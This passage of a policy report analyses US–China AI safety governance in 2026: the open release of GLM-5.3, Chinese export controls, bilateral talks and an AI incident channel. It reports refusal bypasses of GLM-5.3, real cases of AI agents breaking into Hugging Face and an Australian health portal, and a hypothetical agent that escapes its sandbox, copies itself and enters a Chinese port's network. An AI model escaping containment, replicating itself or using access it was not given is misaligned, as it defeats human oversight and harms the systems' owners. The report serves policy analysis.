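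Open release also makes loss of control harder to deal with. TC260 recommends "one-click control" for emergencies, but Z.ai cannot shut down an agent running on someone else's server.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) make the critics' case in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They argue that Z.ai released, "without meaningful safeguards", a model that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques bypassed the model's refusals in most of their attempts but failed against the protected Claude models. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

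Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models and loses customers to cheap Chinese models. But CAISI had already found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and nobody disputes that its weights can't be recalled.

### Why Chinese companies release their models

Chinese developers release models openly partly for commercial reasons. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so developers increasingly depend on foreign demand. A foreign company that does not trust Chinese servers can run an open model on its own servers. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, users liked DeepSeek's early models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough, even where other models performed better.

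Openness also helps a trailing company win users from the leaders. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a large Japanese model partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be built on a DeepSeek model. Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Chinese companies are also short of computing power. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. It still planned to release the weights, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

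The government also sees open models as a form of foreign aid. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes Xi's call in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source." Developing countries that cannot afford to train a frontier model can adapt a Chinese one. They adopt Chinese technical standards in the process, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

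Outside scrutiny is the only one of the usual arguments for openness that directly concerns safety. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai, whereas outsiders can examine Mythos only on Anthropic's terms. This is a real advantage, but if testers find that an open model is dangerous, its developer can no longer withdraw it.

### How Chinese institutions weigh the risks

Concordia AI usually defends China's record on safety, but on 30 September its newsletter AI Safety in China ran an analysis headlined "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Sheehan and Singer found that Chinese regulators at TC260 were already worried in 2025 about the abuse of open models.

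The Chinese government has not settled on a policy for open models. Homeland Security News Wire observes that Xi encouraged open source without conditions, while the state planning agency tied it to compliance systems and the standards body began drafting rules on how companies release and reuse open models. The Jamestown Foundation expects "tiered governance" to balance the benefits against the security risks. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might be about to change.

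Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. That seems right, since Beijing could have stopped any of these releases. But the releases don't show whether officials had examined the risk and accepted it or had not examined it at all.

### The release of GLM-5.3

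Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company kept GLM-5.2's base model and greatly expanded its post-training, in which a model practises tasks after its initial training. Z.ai claimed that its systems, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

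KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article, gives Z.ai's own test results. On CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of Fable 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test, it scored 54.4%, up from its predecessor's 24.4%, but trailed both American models.

Z.ai said these abilities had developed faster than it expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, so the abilities cannot have been a complete surprise.

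Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners during the delay, but My Big Plunge reports that the model was available through Z.ai's coding products.

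The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick notes that the licence is not the permissive MIT licence common for open software, and that the model needs at least 217 GB to run. The licence will not deter a criminal, who can also rent a server and may not need the full model. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention.

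The delay could do little to protect the released model. Z.ai had described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can screen and monitor only on servers it controls, and users can undo the training. To make the weights less dangerous, the company would have had to reduce the model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro two months later.

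Two weeks gave defenders a little extra time. When Z.ai announced the model, only 53 of its findings were public, and the company was still notifying the projects affected by the rest. Anthropic had offered its Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders and never released the weights.

Open models have also helped defenders when closed ones did not. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails on American models had blocked the work.

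Z.ai's caution was genuine but limited. It publicly identified a specific danger and accepted a short delay, then released the model while acknowledging that it could not control how people would modify or use it. The delay shows that Z.ai did not ignore the danger, but a very cautious company would have withheld the weights.

The case is much weaker evidence about state policy. There is no public evidence that a ministry ordered the delay or reviewed the tests, and the filing standard did not require either. Z.ai may still have considered officials' views. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that Z.ai was among the companies in closed-door talks since June on limiting foreign access to China's best models. But leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their weights openly.

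### What the October export controls cover

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export some of these and could not export others at all.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains the test for frontier models. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights or core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

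- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety

By 20 October, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computing power. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is so vague that officials could apply it to almost any leading model.

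The bans would cover more sensitive technology. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists AI that is highly successful at generating malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and copying itself. The bans would also cover advanced agents for military and other highly sensitive uses, and models trained on data that China classifies as "core".

How the controls apply to a restricted frontier model depends on how it leaves China:

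| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through an app or online service | No export licence |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| A company releases new weights openly | Automatic licence |
| A company installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| A company installs it on its own servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |

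The controls therefore cover open weights, but the ministry intends to approve their release almost immediately. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatically licensing technology exports. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He thinks the priority is to monitor releases, but adds that the system would let officials delay or block one later.

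Most of this was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Only a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. That duty has not stopped open releases so far, and Concordia AI's newsletter described the controls as "not the end of open weight". IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week.

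The proposal would probably not have stopped GLM-5.3 either. Z.ai's models are below two trillion parameters, and if GLM-5.3 counted as a top-ten model, Z.ai could have obtained an automatic licence. Only the ban on malicious-code technology might have prevented the release. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), that ban applies to technology that meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Officials would have to decide whether the ban covers a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

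### Safety or technological advantage?

China's Commerce Ministry says its proposed export controls on AI technology are meant to ensure safety. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use such technologies to attack critical systems, and said the controls would help keep AI under human control.

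The ban on malicious-code technology supports this explanation. So does an entry outside the AI list that bans exporting certain techniques for modifying pathogens (National Law Review, *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls*, 2026). These are among the few Chinese measures on catastrophic misuse that may gain legal force.

Other entries have little to do with safety. A terrorist cannot do much with a design for an AI chip, and a more efficient solar panel is not dangerous. A global top-ten ranking measures commercial success at least as well as danger. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mention preventing "the outflow of core technologies" alongside national security. Registration also covers the transfer of technology to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk traces this rule to Meta's attempt to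 buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore.

Beijing may not see two separate purposes. ChinaTalk quotes Xi arguing in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is itself a matter of national security.

The automatic licence for open releases serves neither purpose very well, because it lets foreign rivals study Chinese models and criminals download them. It makes sense mainly as a way to keep Chinese AI spreading abroad while giving officials the power to intervene. The exemption for technology already in the public domain could even make releases less careful, because, as ChinaTalk notes, companies have an incentive to publish new models before the rules become final. Since the rules are export controls, they would not require developers to test models before offering them in China.

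### American open models

American companies release open-weight models too. Meta did the most to popularise the practice with its Llama models from 2023. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run such models, also publishes its own. *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025) discussed OpenAI's plans for an open-weight model as part of a significant shift towards opening leading models.

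OpenAI released that model, gpt-oss, in August 2025 after postponing it for more safety tests. Its researchers had deliberately trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3. This is the right kind of test for an open release, because it estimates how dangerous a criminal could make the model. The protections Z.ai announced mostly concern how its model behaves before anyone alters it. However, OpenAI was giving away a model weaker than its best, which made it easier to be cautious.

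Both the Biden and Trump administrations have supported open models. Under Biden, the Commerce Department concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them. Trump's AI Action Plan leaves the decision to release a model openly to its developer. It encourages open models because start-ups and researchers need them and because they could become global standards. Chinese officials give much the same reasons for supporting open models.

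American enthusiasm for open models has cooled as Chinese companies have come to dominate the field. Axios reported in August 2026 that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate them. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models, has argued that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American.

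### Attitude to risk or commercial position?

Whether a company releases its model weights depends more on its business than on its nationality. A developer that is behind gains users by giving its model away, while the leader would be giving away its main product. Nvidia benefits from open models because they increase demand for its chips. Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that this was a business decision. Openness is therefore a poor measure of disregard for risk, because it would make Nvidia look more reckless than Alibaba and make Alibaba look more responsible each time it closed a model to make money.

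But a commercial motive does not make the release safer. Z.ai knew that its model was unusually good at hacking and published the weights anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI also have commercial reasons to keep their models closed, but they go further and restrict which paying customers can use the models that are best at hacking, at some cost to themselves. The leading Chinese developers therefore accept more risk of misuse by outsiders than the most cautious American ones, and the Chinese government has so far let them.

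That is a narrower charge than disregard for AI risk in general. It has little bearing on whether a laboratory can control its own agents, and the worst known failures to do so in 2026 were at American companies with closed models. It also does not show what Beijing would do about an open model that officials considered dangerous. A better test will come if the ban on exporting malicious-code technology becomes law and a popular Chinese model meets its thresholds, because China would then lose some of its influence abroad by enforcing the ban.

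## What have the two governments agreed on AI, and would an agreement hold?

The United States and China have no binding agreement on AI. Since 2023 they have both signed one international declaration, promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. In November 2026 an American official described a further understanding on military operations, but it does not appear in China's published account of the meeting.

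### From Bletchley to Paris

At the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to cooperate on understanding these risks but took on no specific duties. China accepted in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm more than two and a half years before Xi spoke publicly about loss of control.

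Later that month President Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to start government talks on AI. The only round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two delegations issued no joint statement.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. This was an easy commitment to make, because neither country is known to want a computer that launches missiles by itself, and it does not cover the step before the decision, when a president may learn from software that an attack is on its way.

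At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was one of about 60 signatories of a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The refusals are weak evidence of who fears catastrophe, because the declaration barely dealt with it. Britain, which had founded the first AI safety institute, complained partly that the text did not address harder questions about national security.

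### The SI Dialogue and the incident channel

Official talks resumed only after Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The following week, China's Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). A Fudan University commentary (2026) said the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious, describing the new channels' "uncertain promise".

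The next known talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The Chinese state report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI after several on trade. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, but overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva.

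Xi arrived in Washington three days later. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, he told Trump the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The White House was more specific. Its fact sheet announced an SI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Nobody explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

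Beijing confirmed the main points. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Two days later, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

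Trump and Xi both rebuffed recent calls to slow AI development from people in the American industry who were worried about control, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reposted by ChinaTechNews. Xi's refusal fits badly with his demand that AI always remain under human control, since people trying to control it would want more time. But China is several months behind and has an obvious reason to distrust a pause that would keep it there. Trump also refused, even though the US is ahead, so the episode doesn't show that China is the obstacle to slowing down.

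On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two governments to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. It would be new for the two governments to compare how they test unreleased models. So far only Bessent has described such an exchange, and only as something he expects.

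### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to strengthen communication, guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention weapons or military decisions.

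The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, both sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. Xinhua's English text, however, attributes that statement only to Xi. The only agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and that plan might or might not include AI.

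The next day Bessent gave CNBC a different account. He said that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also quotes a shorter version, that no *major* operation should be launched without a human involved.

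Those statements promise different things. If people must take part in any military decision, a drone is not allowed to choose and attack a truck by itself. But if the rule covers only the launch of major operations, a general can approve an offensive and then let software choose every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same problem and points out that Bessent's version extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to a much wider range of operations.

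*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how it would work by 28 November. Bessent was in the room, so the presidents probably did discuss the subject. Xi may have agreed in general terms that people should stay in charge, which he says often, and Bessent may have understood this as a rule about military operations. The Lima commitment is firmer because both governments published it.

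Trump gave a third version on 20 November, when he told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Twelve days earlier, CBS had broadcast the interview in which he said China had no guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the joint guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

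It is doubtful that the SI Dialogue met in November as planned, and there is no public confirmation that it did. The meeting was the only part of the September agreement with a deadline. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the reports of what Bessent and Trump said afterwards mention a session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' own exchange as the round.

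### Who should make the rules?

China prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported creating an international institution under the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus China's resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has since been set up in Shanghai.

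These forums suit Beijing. Most UN members are developing countries, and many of them want cheap models and training, which China can offer, more than they want safety rules. The Shanghai organisation's work on training and infrastructure also creates customers for Chinese technology. Neither forum has any power to inspect Alibaba or DeepSeek, so a sceptic can reasonably say that China calls for global governance in forums that will never require much of it.

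The proposals still have value, because countries without AI laboratories will also suffer from AI-assisted cyberattacks and are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. But catastrophic risk from frontier AI currently depends mostly on a few companies in two countries, and a General Assembly vote cannot control those companies if Washington and Beijing don't want it to.

Trump rejects this approach. VOA quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' remarks there, including Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

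His "joint guardrails" are barely compatible with this position. Trump objects to rules made by international bodies but seems willing to make a deal with Xi personally. Xi talks about the UN but also negotiates with Trump, so both end up in bilateral talks. That is the right place for an agreement between the two countries that build most of the leading models, although other countries have no say in the result.

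### The case that China would not bargain seriously

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is among the more pessimistic American specialists and doubts Beijing's good faith. At a panel discussion that VOA reported on, he said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China has little reason to accept limits because it is behind but close enough to think it can catch up.

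The American China specialist Hart has also complained that earlier Chinese delegations lacked technical experts. The head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side in Geneva. A diplomat in that position can restate government policy but can't discuss how to detect a model that is hiding its abilities. If China had wanted to solve a technical problem, it would have sent people who understood it.

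China's behaviour in earlier crises is more worrying for an incident channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders have treated communication as a favour to withdraw when they are angry, and a serious AI incident could easily happen at such a time.

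China has a mixed record of keeping its promises to the United States. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The American security firm FireEye observed a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, though the fall began before the agreement. By 2018 a senior NSA official was accusing China of violating the agreement. Under the current trade truce, Bessent said China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials also thought China was delivering too few rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

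On this evidence, China keeps some promises and neglects others. The soybean figures suggest that it keeps them better when the other side can count what is delivered.

### Replies, and doubts about America

McGuire's own position leaves room for some agreement. He told the same panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build confidence between them. Beijing is unlikely to accept limits on its models because it wants to catch up, but it can also want a telephone call if an American AI agent gets into a Chinese power grid. It would give up very little by agreeing to such calls.

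Both sides lacked technical experts, which is easy to correct. The treasury secretary and the trade representative negotiated the incident channel for the United States in September. China has scientists who have spent years discussing these risks with foreigners, and if Beijing leaves them out of the next round too, Hart's complaint will be more convincing.

Wu Xinbo, a foreign policy scholar at Fudan, says working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wants Washington to act first, by dealing with the "negative factors" it has introduced, meaning the new American limits on renting advanced chips remotely that the Commerce Department announced three days before the presidents met. Both analysts were speaking to the state newspaper Global Times for *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US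 relations* (2026), so their views are probably close to official ones.

That timing is a large part of China's case against trusting the United States. Bessent has tried to keep the incident channel separate from the chip dispute. But a Chinese official sees the same government asking for cooperation on AI in New York and tightening access to AI chips before the presidents meet in Shenzhen. If Beijing links the two issues, it could suspend the AI talks to protest the next round of chip controls, as it suspended the arms control talks over Taiwan.

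American policy also changes with the president, and sometimes within one presidency. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In his cabinet, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China while Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ, and a Chinese negotiator cannot know which of them will prevail next year.

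Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times. Trump has about two years left in office, and the next president could drop these arrangements without breaking a law because the Senate has not ratified any of them. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, so in this respect a promise from Beijing may last longer than one from Washington.

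Bessent gave Beijing another reason for doubt when he said in the CNBC interview that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He may be right, and a government that seeks an advantage can still keep a narrow agreement.

### How an incident channel could work

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a warning channel to work, each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and have technical staff handle the notifications. He thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes, neither government had said who would staff the channel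 or what would happen after an alert.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening. The agent finds a flaw in its closed environment, reaches the internet and begins copying itself to other people's servers, looking for more computing power. By Saturday morning, one copy has entered the computer network of a container port in Ningbo, on China's east coast, without anyone telling it to.

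#### The company reports to its own government

The federal government has to learn of the escape first. California's law normally gives the company 15 days to report it, and the report goes to the state's emergency services office, which does not handle relations with China. No general federal law requires the company to tell the federal government, though after the events of 2026 it probably would.

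In the opposite case, with a Chinese agent in an American port, the reporting deadline appears shorter. Since November 2025, China has required most companies to report serious network incidents to the authorities within four hours. But officials wrote this rule mainly with damage to networks and data in mind. A company whose agent has escaped without harming the company's own systems might decide it has nothing to report.

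#### Officials decide whether it is serious enough

Triolo thinks the trigger will probably be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. By that standard, Washington should warn Beijing on Saturday morning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's standard, Washington could wait until the cranes in Ningbo stopped moving, which would be too late for the warning to help the port.

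A low threshold produces earlier warnings but also more of them. If hundreds of agents escape together, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face, and each touches a few foreign websites, the staff in Beijing could receive thousands of alerts about trivial incidents. One solution is to let technical staff exchange minor warnings routinely and involve political leaders only in grave cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

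The two sides also need to agree on what their words mean. Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed that they adopt shared terms for AI risks. This would settle real disagreements as well as problems of translation. An American might describe the Ningbo case as "loss of control", while a Chinese official might file it under *anquan* beside data leaks and foreign sabotage. They would then send it to different departments. A short list of agreed examples, including an agent that copies itself across a border, would help more than a definition of safety.

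#### The technical staff talk

The American team calls its Chinese counterpart late on Saturday night, Beijing time. To be useful, the message has to include the addresses of the servers the agent is using, the accounts it has taken over, when it arrived, and what it does when someone tries to remove it. The person in Beijing has to understand this and be allowed to call the port without first getting a minister's permission.

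Triolo suggests that such staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. On the American side, CAISI is an obvious candidate. On the Chinese side, CnAISDA is a poor match because it is a network with no dedicated staff to take urgent calls at night. China's national computer emergency team, which warned about the OpenClaw agent earlier in the year, would be a better choice.

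#### They decide what to keep secret

The agent got into the port through a software flaw that nobody had known about. If the Americans describe the flaw, the port can fix it, but Chinese intelligence could also use it against American ports before their operators fix it. If the Americans withhold the details, other copies of the agent can get in the same way. The Chinese side also has reason to withhold information, since confirming which of the port's systems the agent reached would show a foreign government where they are weak.

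The two teams could deal with this in stages. The Americans could send the server addresses at once, warn the software's maker, and describe the flaw to Beijing when a repair is ready a day or two later. Security researchers already handle newly found flaws in roughly this way. The port would remain exposed for a short time, and China would have to accept that the Americans had withheld information.

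#### Beijing decides whether to believe it

Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the two may look identical to people at the port of Ningbo. An intelligence agency could break into the port's systems and then blame a runaway AI agent, so a warning alone would not prove that the incident was an accident.

An early warning is still some evidence that the government sending it is innocent. A government that wants to stay hidden in a network does not normally alert the network's owner, and one that hands over the addresses of the attacking servers gives up the means of continuing the attack. If Washington waits a week and explains only after Chinese engineers have traced the intrusion to California, the explanation will sound like an excuse. Much of the channel's value therefore depends on how quickly the first message arrives.

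This hypothetical is plausible. VOA mentions that Australia later found that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack, but Beijing would have had plenty of reason to suspect one.

### What can each side check?

| Commitment | What the other side can check | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attend the SI Dialogue | Who comes, and how often | Whether the delegates can speak frankly or decide anything |
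| Warn about serious incidents | Incidents that reach its own networks, if it can trace them | Incidents that stay inside a company or leave no clear trail |
| Exchange testing methods | Tests that it can repeat on released models, especially open-weight ones | Results for unreleased and military models |
| Keep people in control of nuclear weapons and major military operations | Almost nothing in peacetime | How the command systems work, and whether an officer really reviews the machine's advice |
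| Limit the training of frontier models (not agreed) | Large data centres, their power supply and some chip sales | What the chips are computing, and whether other sites exist |

The military understanding is the hardest of these to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but they can't tell from the outside whether an officer decides on a strike himself or approves whatever appears on his screen. Neither army would let foreigners examine its software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on AI recommendations. American commanders would face the same pressure, and an army could give an officer three seconds to approve a strike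 and still truthfully say that "a human is involved".

A promise that nobody can verify may still hold if breaking it brings little advantage. Neither president gains from letting a computer start a nuclear war, so the Lima commitment will probably last without inspectors. The incident channel has a fairly good chance of holding too, because a government that hides an AI agent's escape avoids embarrassment but risks having the other side mistake an accident for an attack. Governments would be most tempted to stay silent when the agent came from a military or intelligence project, which is also when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

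A limit on training would be much harder to keep. Both governments would know that a country that secretly continued while its rival stopped could gain a large lead. Such an agreement would need inspectors in data centres or devices that record what the chips are doing, and neither government has proposed this. The two would have to let each other see inside some of their most closely guarded buildings.

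Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests starting with something easier, a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The two governments could also rehearse their response to an invented incident like the one in Ningbo, which would show whether anyone answers the phone without revealing any secrets. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Naming the people who will staff the channel would be more useful than another statement about human control.

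## How does belief in Chinese disregard affect policy?

Caution puts the United States at little disadvantage if China is careful too, but could leave it behind in a technology with military uses if China is not. American officials' beliefs about China can therefore change their policy even when those beliefs are wrong. A simple game-theory model shows how this happens and when the beliefs make no difference.

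### A two-country game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to be careful with AI or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

If p is Washington's estimate of the chance that China will be careful, being careful gives the United States an average of 4p, because it gets 4 if China is careful and 0 if China races. Racing gives it 3 if China is careful and 2 if China races, an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore at least as good as racing when 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

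American officials who put the chance that China will take care at 80% expect 3.2 from care and 2.8 from racing, so they choose care. If speeches about a China without guardrails lower their estimate to 50%, they expect 2 from care and 2.5 from racing, so they race, even though nothing in China has changed. If Chinese officials come to think the same of America, both countries race, each gets 2 instead of 4, and each can cite the other's racing as proof that it was right.

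The threshold is above one half because a government loses 2 points if it trusts a rival that races, but only 1 if it races against a careful rival. A government with no idea what its rival will do should therefore race.

Note that p measures what China will do, not what its leaders fear, and a frightened government may still race.

If the payoff for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is more than the 4p from being careful, whatever p is, so even a government certain that its rival will be careful does better by racing. Both countries race and get 2 each, though each would get 4 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and whether China takes AI risk seriously has no bearing on the best choice in it.

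### Which game applies?

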